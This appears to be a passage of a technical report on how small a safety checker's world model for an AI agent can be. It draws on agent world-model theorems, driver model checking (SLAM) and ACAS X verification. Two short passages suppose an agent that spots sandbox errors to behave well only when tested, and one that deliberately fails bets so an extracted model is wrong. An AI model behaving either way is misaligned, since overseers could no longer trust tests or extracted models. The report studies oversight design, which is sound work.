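Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that for agents that don't act at random, much simpler bets are enough, such as a choice between getting s′ four times in a row and avoiding it nine times in a row. The error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n as the depth n grows.

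Cifuentes also proved that the theorem holds when the agent cannot see the state, even if all states look the same to it. An agent that wanders at random will eventually take action a in state s as often as the bet requires. The only skill it needs is to pick the likelier side at the start, and it may never learn that it won. This works because the goals have no time limit and name the true states. If the goals named only what the agent can observe, and everything looked the same, the best agent would not need to know any transition probability. The paper leaves open how much an agent must know in less extreme cases of this kind.

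In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether any realistic agent could be good at all goals. They proved that if a suboptimal agent chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, its failure rate cannot stay below any fixed level short of 1 as goals get longer. They therefore looked at individual transitions, and showed that if an agent does well on bets about one transition, its implied probability for that transition must be accurate, whatever it gets wrong elsewhere. At depth 100, their error bound is 0.0067, compared with 0.0531 from the bound of Richens and colleagues.

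In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues tested which transitions an agent's model had right. They put a key and a door at some of the transitions that passed, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed. The agent took a nearly optimal route to the key and the door, but it wandered on the way to the pen and paper and often got stuck in loops. So an agent can succeed at a task while being wrong about much of the world, as the narrowing reply would suggest. But the method can only confirm what people already know, because it compares the model with the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate of it.

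### From agents to checkers

All these theorems concern what an agent contains. They show that someone could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses these probabilities to plan. They also set no minimum size for a separate model that checks the agent. A gate with a narrow model can check an agent with a broad one, as long as the narrow model is right about violations.

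The argument does carry over to a checker that can answer equally varied questions. Suppose people can name any state, action and next state, and ask whether the transition probability is above any limit they choose. They can start with one half, then ask about a quarter or three quarters depending on the answer, and so on. Ten correct answers narrow the probability to a range less than 0.001 wide. Repeating this for every transition recovers the full model to that precision. Unlike the bets, these questions don't require anyone to visit a state twice, so they also work for irreversible events.

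With one fixed safety rule and one fixed limit, the checker gives one yes-or-no answer for each action in each state. An environment like the experiment's, with 20 states and 5 actions, needs 100 answers, while a full model can have 1,900 free numbers. So a company that sells a checker for one rule can leave out most of the full model. But if every customer can write new rules and set new limits, the checker must contain more of the full model as they do so.

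Nayebi's results for agents with partial observation come close to describing such a checker. The agent separately reports whether some event is more likely than not to follow a given sequence of actions, and this report has no effect on the world. To do well, the agent must remember enough to tell apart any two histories for which the tests have clearly different answers. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

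Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it in safety checks, which would be useful where the agent understands the environment better than its supervisors do. But their guarantee depends on the agent doing well on the bets. An agent that deliberately picked the wrong sides would have a high failure rate, and the extracted model could then be badly wrong. People couldn't detect this from the choices alone, because, as Lu and colleagues proved, when an agent does badly on a set of goals, the same behaviour looks competent under some false model of the world.

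### A model for any agent

*AI in a vat*, by Fernando Rosas, Alexander Boyd and Manuel Baltieri, starts from a list of outcomes instead of a range of goals. Its central concept is the *interface*, which gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions:

p(y₀, y₁, …, yₜ | a₀, a₁, …, aₜ).

Here a₀ is the action at the first step, y₀ is the outcome, and so on. Later actions cannot affect earlier outcomes. The definition does not depend on how the agent works or what it wants. A model that reproduces the interface will therefore serve any agent with the same actions, however capable that agent is.

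Many models can reproduce the same interface, and some are much larger than others. A modeller can shrink a model without changing the interface by merging equivalent states. Two states are equivalent if, for each action, every outcome has the same probability in both states and both are equally likely to lead to each group of equivalent states.

The modeller can also start from the interface itself and sort histories, which are records of past actions and outcomes. Two histories belong in the same group if every future sequence of actions would have the same outcome probabilities after both. Each group then becomes one state of a new model. The paper proves that this is the smallest *predictive* model, meaning the smallest whose state contains only information from the past. (Other kinds of model can sometimes have fewer states. Some achieve this with negative "probabilities", which makes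 them hard to interpret.)

The sorting uses only the allowed actions, the listed outcomes and the statistics that connect them, so two worlds that match in these respects have the same smallest predictive model even if they differ in every other way. Removing an outcome from the list can make the model smaller, because there is less to predict. But it also removes the outcome from the histories, and the model may then need extra states to track what it can still infer. The narrowing reply amounts to cutting the list to one *violation bit*, which is 1 at any step where a violation happens and 0 otherwise. Two toy examples, made up for this report, show how much the effect of this cut can vary.

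### A counter and a secret code

Suppose an agent has a red button and thousands of other actions, and the only violation is the third press of the button. The smallest predictive model is a counter with four states: no presses, one press, two presses, and three or more. If two histories have the same count, the same future actions will cause a violation after both, whatever else the agent did. The counter contains nothing else about the world, yet it correctly predicts whether any sequence of actions will cause a violation, including sequences nobody foresaw.

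But the counter is enough only if the agent's own presses are the only thing that can cause the violation. If the agent can pay someone else to press the button, the result of the payment depends on what that person does, so the model has to include that person.

Now suppose the violation is typing a secret six-digit code into a keypad. The outcome is still a single bit, but the model must contain the code. Each of the million possible codes would produce a different interface, in which only that code causes a violation. To reproduce the right interface, the model must specify one code in a million, which takes about 20 bits.

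This model needs only two states, before and after the violation, if the agent types the whole code in one action and only the first success counts as a violation. The code is part of the rule for moving between those states, so people may need to know a lot to build a model even when it has few states. The code could be any fact, such as the weight of a parcel, so enough of these locks would make many unrelated facts matter to safety, as the football result did for the flood barrier.

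If the builders know only that someone chose the code at random, their model can at best give the right probabilities, and doing so makes it enormous. It has to record every code the agent has tried, because a failed code will fail again and each untried code becomes slightly more likely to work. The model needs a separate state for each possible set of failed codes, and there are about 2^1,000,000 such sets.

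A gate can avoid the problem by blocking everything the agent types into the keypad. This is a sound over-approximation, so it needs neither the code nor a record of past attempts. It causes false alarms for the other 999,999 codes, but these matter little if the agent has no legitimate use for the keypad. The results in *AI in a vat* do not cover this option because they concern models that reproduce an interface exactly, which a gate does not need to do to be safe.

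### Gates and sandboxes

A *sandbox* is a simulated environment for testing an agent before it acts in the real world. It needs a much larger model than a gate does, even if the testers care only about violations. A gate runs while the agent acts in the real world, so it can read the agent's real observations as they arrive and has to predict only the violation bit. In a sandbox, the model must also produce the observations, such as web pages, replies to emails and program output. These observations are added to the list of outcomes, so the modeller can no longer merge states that look different to the agent.

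Suppose the room with the red button also has 20 lamps, all off at the start. The agent can switch each one on or off and look at it later. The lamps have no effect on the button, so a gate still needs only the four-state counter. A sandbox must also store which lamps are on, or the agent might switch on a lamp, look again and find it off. The lamps have 2²⁰ possible settings, so the smallest predictive model for the sandbox has 4 × 2²⁰ = 4,194,304 states.

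Wrong observations matter because agents act on them. For example, a sandbox with the wrong chance of rain would mislead testers about an agent that presses a harmful button only in dry weather. An agent might also notice an error in the sandbox, infer that it is being tested, and behave well only in the test. If the sandbox must work for any agent, it cannot contain any error that some agent could detect.

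Even so, a sandbox can leave out whatever no agent with that interface could detect. *AI in a vat* gives the example of a robot with a deck of 13 cards. The robot can move the top card to the back or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. A full model would need a state for each of the 13! arrangements, about 6.2 billion. A model that remembers the colours the robot has seen since the last shuffle, in order, needs at most 16,383. (The paper's own estimate is about 13², because it keeps only the numbers of red and black cards. Their order matters too, since the cards come round again.)

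An agent that reads web pages can detect far more than the colour of a card, so a sandbox for it can leave out much less. A gate for the same agent can still be small, but scripts raise the same problem as the timer in the rain-and-button example. Suppose a script will press the red button three times tomorrow if the seventh lamp is on. The gate must either block the script or predict whether the lamp will be on, as well as count the presses.

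## Device drivers: one rule checked against every run

To approve a script, a gate has to predict what the script will do every time it runs, under any conditions. Software engineers have the same problem with ordinary programs, and for some programs they can solve it, one rule at a time, with *software model checking*. This method, the strongest working example of the narrowing reply, covers every input and every run, even though its model of the program may contain only two or three yes-or-no facts.

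Microsoft applied the method to *device drivers*, the programs that connect hardware such as printers and disks to the operating system. Most Windows drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the system, so one faulty driver can crash the whole computer. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) reports that driver bugs caused 85% of system crashes in Windows XP. In 2000, Microsoft researchers Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani started a project called SLAM to check drivers automatically. It became the engine of a tool called Static Driver Verifier.

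The project's aim was narrow from the start. Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004) recall in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* that computer scientists had once hoped to prove programs fully correct, but many had since settled for checking partial specifications. Static Driver Verifier checks whether a driver follows the rules for calling the kernel's functions, but not whether it does its job, such as making a printer print. Its developers hypothesized that only a small part of a driver's state matters to any one rule.

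### Checking a lock

A *lock* stops two parts of a system from changing the same data at once. A driver acquires the lock, does its work and releases the lock. The rule is that acquiring and releasing must alternate, because a driver that tries to acquire a lock it already holds can wait forever for itself to release it.

Ball and Rajamani (2001), in *Automatically Validating Temporal Safety Properties of Interfaces*, explain their method with a piece of driver code that runs roughly as follows:

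1. Acquire the lock.
2. Copy the packet counter into a second variable, the old count.
3. If a request is waiting, release the lock, process the request and add one to the counter.
4. If the counter differs from the old count, go back to step 1.
5. Release the lock.

SLAM uses *predicate abstraction*, which replaces the program with a simpler one whose only variables are yes-or-no facts, or predicates, about the original. It starts with one predicate, "the lock is held", which becomes true when the program acquires the lock and false when the program releases it. SLAM drops every statement that cannot change the predicate. Where the original program tests a condition that the predicate doesn't determine, such as whether a request is waiting, the simpler program may take either branch.

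A *model checker* then explores every state the simple program can reach. This is practical because the program has few states. With one predicate, a driver of 100,000 lines has about 200,000 states, two for each line. In the example, the model checker finds a path that breaks the rule: acquire the lock, skip step 3, go back to step 1 and acquire the lock again.

SLAM checks whether the real code can follow this path. Step 2 makes the two counts equal, and they stay equal if the driver skips step 3. But the driver goes back to step 1 only if they differ. No run can follow the path, so it is a false alarm. SLAM identifies the fact that rules out the path (the counter equals the old count) and adds it as a second predicate.

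In the new simple program, step 2 makes the second predicate true, adding one to the counter makes it false, and step 4 goes back only if it is false. The model checker finds that only two combinations can occur at step 4. Either the driver holds the lock and the counts are equal, so it goes on to release the lock, or the lock is free and the counts differ, so it goes back to acquire the lock. The rule therefore holds in every run, however many requests arrive and in whatever order. The simple program contains no requests or packets, and it doesn't track the counter's value.

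Like the football result in the flood-barrier example, the packet counter has nothing to do with the rule, but the driver's code uses it to determine when to acquire the lock. When SLAM raises a false alarm, it analyzes the code to identify the facts that show the alarm is false, so nobody has to specify which facts are relevant.

### Why a pass can be trusted

The simple program is a sound over-approximation of the driver. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, set out the general argument for such models. Let h be a function that assigns each state of the real system to a state of the small model. Many real states may share one model state, but a violation never shares one with a safe state. The model allows a step from x to y exactly when

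s → t is possible in reality for some s and t with h(s) = x and h(t) = y.

The model allows every step of any real run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, so h(s₀), h(s₁), …, h(sₙ) is a run of the model. If the real run ends in a violation, the model's run does too. Therefore, if no run of the model ends in a violation, no real run does either.

A rule can fail in the model even though it holds in the real system, because the model may allow runs that can't happen. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose a model merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". Because green leads to yellow, the model allows a step from "go" to "go", which can repeat forever. The rule that the light always turns red again therefore fails in the model, though it is true of the real light.

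The argument doesn't depend on how likely any run is. This matters for an agent that searches for its model's mistakes, because the only mistakes it can find in a sound model are false alarms. But the guarantee covers only rules about what happens in every run, so passing the lock rule doesn't show that the driver can ever do anything useful.

SLAM removed the false alarm about the lock through *counterexample-guided refinement*, which Clarke and colleagues automated for hardware designs. Their program starts with a coarse model and checks the rule. If it finds a violation, it tests the violation against the full design. If the violation can't occur there, the program splits one of the model's states to remove it, as one would split "go" back into green and yellow, and checks the rule again. Finding the split that keeps the model smallest is computationally very hard, so the program uses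 a faster method that usually comes close. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 350 variables, it found a subtle error after three refinements. Two other versions of the same kind of checker could not handle the design.

For a finite design and the usual kinds of rule, this process always ends with a proof or a real violation. But most drivers are written in C, and a C program can have an unlimited number of states. SLAM might therefore keep adding predicates forever, so its users set a time limit. A check that runs out of time hasn't proved that the driver follows the rule, so a cautious gate would have to treat it as an alarm.

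### The operating system around the driver

A driver calls functions in Windows, and Windows calls functions in the driver. Static Driver Verifier analyses the driver with a simplified model of Windows, which its developers wrote by hand, instead of the Windows code itself. The model includes a short stand-in, or *stub*, for each Windows function that a driver might call. For example, one Windows function gives a driver access to hardware for transferring data. Its stub only returns "success" or "insufficient resources", and the checker tries both results at every call.

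Ball and colleagues describe this model as hostile because it subjects the driver to failures that testers would struggle to produce. The tool found an error in the driver for the parallel port, a socket once used for printers. If the system was closing the port just as the user pulled a laptop out of its docking station, the driver would report twice that the same request was finished. By the second report, another part of the system might already be using the request's memory. The tool found this error without anyone having to think of the docking station. The driver had about 24,500 lines of code, and the error had survived code reviews and extensive testing.

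A stub must allow everything the real function can do that is relevant to the rule, but no theorem guarantees that it does. The developers relied on the Windows source code and the company's leading driver experts, which few outsiders could have consulted, and they still had to rewrite parts of the model as problems came up.

### Bugs, false alarms and misses

In the first tests, on three drivers, SLAM needed at most one extra predicate to check the lock rule. A rule about how drivers finish or postpone requests was harder to check, and took 33 predicates and four rounds on one driver. The fourth round revealed a bug in the rule as the researchers had written it, rather than in the driver.

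By 2006 the tool had checked 126 drivers against more than 60 rules and reported 206 defects. Ball and colleagues investigated 65 of these with the drivers' developers. They found that 53 were real, and they traced the 12 false reports to mistakes in the rules or in the model of Windows.

In *SLAM2*, Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010) then measured how much a new engine improved the tool by testing it on 69 drivers, some with deliberate defects.

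| Engine | Rules and Windows model | Checks | No result | Defects reported | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4,692 | 285 (6%) | 157 | 31 (20%) |
| Old | New | 5,727 | 123 (2%) | 564 | 51 (9%) |
| New | New | 5,727 | 187 (3%) | 512 | 2 (0.4%) |

With the old engine, the share of false reports fell by more than half after the developers improved the rules and the Windows model. The new engine removed nearly all the rest. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, a retrospective on the project, gives a higher rate of false reports, 10%, for the same type of driver. It also says the tool found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers during the development of Windows 7, after Microsoft had run all its other tools. In a separate run, the tool checked 100 drivers against 80 rules in about 30 hours on one eight-core machine. More than 97% of the 8,000 checks ended in a pass or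 a bug report within the 20-minute limit for each check.

In theory the tool has no misses, but the theorem applies to the method, not to the software that implements it. The old engine had a flaw that made some of its simple programs leave out things the driver could do. In 64 checks, the old engine passed a driver and the new one ran out of time or memory. Ball and colleagues had strong evidence that the flaw explained these passes, though they did not investigate each one. They also compared the new engine with Yogi, another Microsoft engine, and in eight checks Yogi passed a driver in which the new engine found a real defect.

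The proof also assumes, as Ball and Rajamani's analysis does, that arithmetic on a memory address always gives an address within the same object. But in C, a faulty program can write past the end of one object and change another, perhaps a lock, and the simple program has no such runs. *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* (Lahiri, Lal and colleagues, 2020) cites studies that attribute as much as 70% of the security bugs in Microsoft's products to memory errors, which include this kind of fault.

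### When the surroundings have no good model

Lahiri and colleagues wanted to extend the tool to new rules and to new classes of driver, such as those for cameras and audio. They found that building a Windows model for each new class would take several weeks to several months and close help from experts. Many of the existing stubs could also return a null pointer, an address that points to nothing, whether or not the real function would do so. This did no harm under the old rules, but it caused numerous false alarms under a new rule against using null pointers. The stubs were adequate for one purpose but not for another, as Parker's view would lead us to expect.

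The researchers replaced the hostile model with a friendly one. The tool drops an alarm if it can find a reasonable assumption about the driver's surroundings that would prevent it. For example, if a function fails only when the code that calls it passes it memory that is no longer in use, the tool assumes that no caller does this. Across nearly a thousand drivers, this approach suppressed tens of thousands of alarms and found 112 real bugs. But passing the check no longer proves that a driver is correct, because the assumptions may be false. Lahiri and colleagues claim only that the tool finds more bugs, not that it finds them all. They lacked a good model of the surroundings, so they gave up the guarantee in order to keep false alarms at a tolerable level.

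Microsoft no longer supports Static Driver Verifier. In its *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, it told developers that the driver kit for the 24H2 version of Windows would not include the tool. Its documentation, *Static Driver Verifier Concepts*, now directs them to CodeQL, which searches code for patterns that people describe in a query language. A query that finds nothing does not in itself prove that every run obeys a rule. Microsoft made the change because CodeQL works on more kinds of driver project and lets outside developers write their own queries. Several developers replied that the old tool had become hard to run, and one complained that Microsoft's older checkers now missed serious errors they had once caught. Even Microsoft stopped maintaining a sound checker for Windows drivers, although the method itself had not failed.

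### What could stand in for source code?

In the lock example, a model with two facts covers every run of the driver, but SLAM reads the driver's full source code at every stage. It uses the code to work out what each statement does to the predicates, show that the statements it drops can't affect the lock, tell false alarms from real ones and find the missing fact. *Static verification for memory safety of Linux kernel drivers* (Vasilyev, 2018) notes that formal methods generally need the whole program and a complete model of its environment. So although the lock example seems to refute the collapse argument, the argument can return in another form. Perhaps a small model can cover every action, but only someone with a complete description of the world can know that it does.

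This objection is partly right. SLAM doesn't need a full understanding of the driver. It translates the source code one statement at a time and never calculates everything the driver does. It also doesn't need the source code of Windows, because the stubs allow for a range of behaviour. Trusting the small model takes far less than global correctness, but it does require a complete list of the things that can change the lock and a limit on what each of them can do.

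A program's source code supplies most of this list, but the physical world has no equivalent. For example, the counter of red-button presses is a sound model only if nothing but the agent can press the button. If the button were a variable in a program, a tool could search the code for every statement that might change it. In a real room, a cleaner might lean on the button or a wiring fault might have the same effect as a press, and no file lists every such possibility.

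Sometimes a modeller can use a limit set by physical law instead of the list. An aircraft can turn only so sharply, whatever its pilot intends, and some researchers hope to find similar over-approximations in biology. But no known law usefully limits what a person might do after reading an email. A modeller could treat people as Static Driver Verifier treats Windows, and allow for every possible response. This works for the lock because the stubs can return any answer without affecting the lock. But if an agent emails a stranger, the stranger's possible responses include harmful acts, so the check would have to block every email.

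Refinement is also harder outside a computer. SLAM can prove that an alarm is false without running the driver. People usually have to rely on past cases or a trial to decide whether an action in the world is dangerous. A trial that ends well shows only that no harm occurred that time. If such evidence leads them to remove a real possibility from the model, the model will produce misses, as SLAM's old engine did.

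The closest equivalent to a driver check for an AI agent is to make the agent act through software whose source code is available. Suppose a company's agent can pay bills only by calling one function, and the rule is that no payment above $1,000 goes out without a person's approval. Engineers can treat the agent as the driver check treats Windows, as a hostile environment that may call the function at any time with any input, and verify the function's code. They need no model of the agent's reasoning or of the economy. But the rule covers calls to the function, not their consequences. A $900 payment might buy something dangerous, just as a driver can obey every rule in Static Driver Verifier and still crash the computer. The engineers must also know that the agent has no other way to spend money, such as persuading an employee to pay, and they can't learn that from the function's code.

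## Aircraft collision avoidance

For aircraft, the laws of motion can partly replace the source code used in a driver check. Researchers have proved that certain instructions to pilots prevent a collision, whichever of infinitely many paths a pilot takes in following them. The proof uses limits on how quickly an aircraft can climb or descend.

### One forbidden event

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed if one comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to succeed it. ACAS X has to prevent one event, a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The zone to protect is shaped like a hockey puck, 1,000 feet across and 200 feet tall, centered on one aircraft. The other aircraft,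 called the intruder, must stay out of it.

For an encounter with one intruder, the version that researchers verified has 16 instructions, called *advisories*, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It chooses among them using a huge table that its designers computed in advance. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each alert, because pilots won't accept a system that keeps interrupting them. The table therefore trades some safety for fewer alerts, and its scores alone don't show whether a particular advisory is safe. Verifying the table directly is infeasible because it gives rise to at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021).

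In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues analyzed the advisories without using the table. For each advisory, they worked out the positions and speeds from which following it is certain to prevent a near collision. These make up the advisory's *safe region*. They extended the method in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016) and compared the regions with the real table.

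### The lowest path a pilot may fly

Let r be the horizontal distance to the intruder, h the intruder's height above the pilot's own aircraft and v the own aircraft's vertical speed. If the aircraft are flying head-on and the intruder is level, the equations of motion are

r′ = −r_v, h′ = −v, v′ = a,

where a prime marks a rate of change, r_v is the speed at which the aircraft approach each other and a is the vertical acceleration the pilot chooses. An intruder that climbs or descends steadily only shifts v by a constant, and the researchers proved that encounters at other angles reduce to the same equations with a narrower puck.

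The model assumes that both aircraft fly in straight lines as seen from above, that the intruder's vertical speed never changes and that the system has exact data on every position and speed. It also assumes that the pilot starts complying within five seconds of a first advisory, or three seconds of one that strengthens it. The pilot then accelerates at no less than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, or a third for a strengthened advisory, until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. The model also allows the pilot to climb faster than the advisory requires.

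That leaves infinitely many possible paths, but for a climb advisory only the lowest one matters. On this path, the pilot accelerates at exactly the minimum rate, a_lo, until the aircraft reaches exactly the minimum speed, v_lo, and then holds that speed. With an immediate response, the height gained after t seconds is

h_n(t) = vt + ½a_lo t² while the aircraft is accelerating, and

h_n(t) = v_lo t − (v_lo − v)²/(2a_lo) afterwards.

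Every other path that complies with the advisory is at least as high. The advisory is therefore safe if, at every time t,

|r − r_v t| > 500 or h < h_n(t) − 100.

The intruder is then always either to the side of the puck or below it. The model is a sound over-approximation of the pilot, just as the stubs in a driver check over-approximate Windows. It predicts only how low the aircraft could go, not how the pilot will fly.

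Allowing for more pilot behaviour means an advisory must come earlier to count as safe. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same height, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. If the pilot responds at once, the advisory is safe as long as the intruder is more than 5.6 seconds away from coming within 500 feet horizontally. If the pilot flies level for five seconds first, the threshold rises to 10.6 seconds. If the pilot might instead accelerate downwards at half of g for those five seconds, it rises to about 45 seconds. Such a pilot is unlikely, but a model that allows for one will reject the advisory in many encounters where the climb would have worked.

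Jeannin and colleagues checked their proofs with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. The work took hundreds of hours of human effort, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which describes a way to generate such regions automatically. Jeannin's team's original formula referred to every future moment, so to test the table quickly, they derived one that doesn't and proved the two equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this change of formula as a case study.

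### Checking 648 billion situations

Jeannin and colleagues tested a version of the table that stores scores for 648 billion combinations of distance, speeds, angle and previous advisory. Checking them took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. The team counted a situation as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety condition and some other advisory would have passed.

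The first comparison covered only the roughly 196 billion situations in which no advisory was yet in force, and produced about 15 billion counterexamples. In one of them, the own aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder 600 feet above it, which is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither aircraft changes its vertical speed, the own aircraft will pass about 560 feet above the intruder in 20 seconds. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off immediately will pass the intruder with about 30 feet of vertical separation. The designers had found the same fault in simulations and were already correcting it. In other counterexamples the advice had no apparent benefit, because the vertical speeds it ruled out would have avoided the intruder and some of those it allowed would not.

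Most of the 15 billion counterexamples were less worrying. When the team ran many of them through the full ACAS X system, it resolved them with a later advisory. The first safety condition had counted these cases as failures because it required each advisory to prevent a collision even if the pilot followed it forever. ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it only if the aircraft keep converging, so its designers regarded these counterexamples as false alarms.

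The team therefore defined an advisory as *safeable* if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. The check finds the lowest and highest points that a pilot complying with the first advisory could reach after a few seconds. It then tests whether the strongest follow-up in the same direction, or the strongest reversal, would keep the aircraft apart from there on. The model only has to predict whether the aircraft can still be kept apart when the next advisory takes effect, not how the rest of the encounter will unfold.

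With this condition, the number of counterexamples fell from billions to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. Both extremes came from the longest delays tested. The low figure assumes a pilot who hardly changes vertical speed before responding and then does only what the advisory requires, while the high figure allows for sharp manoeuvres both before and after. In one of the remaining cases, the own aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute and an intruder 300 feet above is descending at 3,000. The table advises maintaining the descent. A second advisory would take effect too late, because even the strongest descent advisory, 2,500 feet per minute, is too slow to keep the aircraft below the intruder. An immediate "do not descend" advisory would have left a way to avoid the collision.

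In another 11 to 14 billion situations, no advisory passed the check. Some of these cannot be made safe, since the table includes positions where the intruder is already inside the puck. Others may be safe, because the team proved that its conditions are enough for safety but not that they are necessary. A gate would have no action it could approve in any of these situations, so it has to keep the system from reaching them.

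The proofs cover the safe regions, not ACAS X itself. The comparison tested the table only at its stored points, while the real system interpolates between them and relies on imperfect sensors. A safeable advisory guarantees only that a later advisory could keep the aircraft safe, not that the table will contain that advisory.

### Always keeping a way out

Engineers use the same idea in many other machines, in a design called the *Simplex architecture*. A capable but unverified controller runs the machine. A decision module monitors the machine and switches control to a simple, verified controller (the fallback) while the fallback can still keep the machine safe.

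It can be hard to verify even a simple controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed how to do without this step. Their model of the machine is

x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i, w_i),

where x_i is the state at step i, u_i the command and w_i a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, from a set of possible disturbances. A sequence of commands is *permanently safe* if no possible disturbance leads to a forbidden state while the machine carries out the sequence and then repeats the last command forever. A command is *recoverable* if, whatever the disturbance, a permanently safe sequence exists from the state it leads to. At each step:

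1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands that should bring the machine to safety afterwards.
3. The decision module checks the whole sequence against the model. If it is permanently safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the check fails or takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

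If the machine starts with a permanently safe sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one, the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, because the module replaces the stored sequence only with another safe one. A module that rejected every proposal would also meet these conditions, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second theorem. If the main controller proposes only recoverable commands, and the backup controller and the decision module are as good as possible, the machine always carries out the main controller's commands.

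The researchers tested the design on simulated F-16s that started in a circle and flew towards each other. The backup controller used neural networks compressed from the table of another version of ACAS X, which was designed for two aircraft. When three aircraft used these networks alone, two of them passed 175 feet apart. With the decision module and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the three stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely with the module, staying at least 1,500.5 feet apart. Four aircraft crossed safely with or without the module, but the changes to the main controller's planned paths were smaller with it.

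Like any gate with a fallback, the decision module doesn't have to predict what the main controller will do next, but its model has to be right about the effects of every command the controller might propose. In the F-16 tests the model was exact because the module checked plans with the same equations that moved the simulated aircraft. For a real aircraft, the module has to check plans against a set of disturbances wide enough to cover the model's errors, and fewer plans pass as that set widens.

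The design also needs a safe plan to exist. A car can pull over and stop, and a drone can land. Aircraft that can't stop in mid-air can fly in circles that don't cross, which was the starting plan for the F-16s. Stopping is a safe plan for a software agent only if nothing it has already started, such as a script on another computer, will do harm later.

### Guards with simpler models

A decision module can check plans perfectly and still approve one that leads to a crash if its model is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, discuss this problem for self-driving cars, which use machine learning to model the road from camera images and other sensor data. They argue that nobody can give strong assurance that such a model is accurate. Engineers can program a guard by traditional methods and be highly confident in the program, but a guard that relies on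 the car's model inherits its errors. The engineers must therefore either find a way to assure the car's model or give the guard a simpler one that they can assure separately.

Automatic emergency braking takes the second approach. It needs only a simple sensor, such as radar, and a model of how the vehicle brakes. Engineers can assure it for a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. It doesn't need to identify the obstacle, so it may brake hard for a cardboard box that the car could have driven over. Sudden braking can itself cause a rear-end collision, and the system doesn't address other dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an intermediate layer that would detect possible hazards earlier and change lanes. This layer would use machine learning and lack the same assurance, but it would be meant to reduce how often the emergency brake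 has to act, not to guarantee safety.

A guard can use a simpler model, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider the protection crude. They would rather assure the main model if someone finds a way. They are less hopeful about general-purpose systems such as language models. When developers don't know where people will use a system, they can't anticipate its specific hazards, so they can't decide what the guard's model should contain.

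The safe regions for ACAS X are an example of a simpler, separately assured model. They use a few equations that are independent of the probabilistic model behind the table, and they are precise enough to expose bad advice that isn't obvious from the table's scores. Aviation has three features that make such a model unusually easy to build, and an agent that can send emails and run code has none of them. First, there are only a few advisories, and each limits only vertical speed. Second, the equations of motion are well known. Third, harm can occur in only one way, when two aircraft get too close, so the model can leave out who is on board, why they are flying and almost everything else about the world.

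The model still leaves out things that matter. An intruder can turn or change its vertical speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* partly addresses this by treating the encounter as a game in which the other pilot decides independently. A pilot may also not follow the system's advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. The equations include the height difference between the aircraft but omit their height above the ground.

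### The collision near Washington

A proof that an advisory is safe can't prevent a collision if the system doesn't issue the advisory. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided about 278 feet above sea level near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The airliner carried TCAS, not ACAS X. As the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), TCAS gives two levels of alert. A *traffic advisory* warns of a nearby aircraft, and a *resolution advisory* tells the pilot how to avoid it. The airliner's crew received a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, but the airline's manual told pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The crew received no resolution advisory because TCAS blocks these below about 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft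 is descending, and below about 1,100 feet when it is climbing.

Wagner (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that TCAS worked as designed. Its designers had set the altitude limits to reduce nuisance alerts. In the early years, aircraft waiting to take off triggered resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders can signal whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes lower limits possible, but nobody lowered them. The standard for the airliner version of ACAS X has the same limits, and no airline was using that version when the NTSB published its report. With those limits, ACAS X would have given the crew a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier than TCAS did, but still no instruction to climb or descend.

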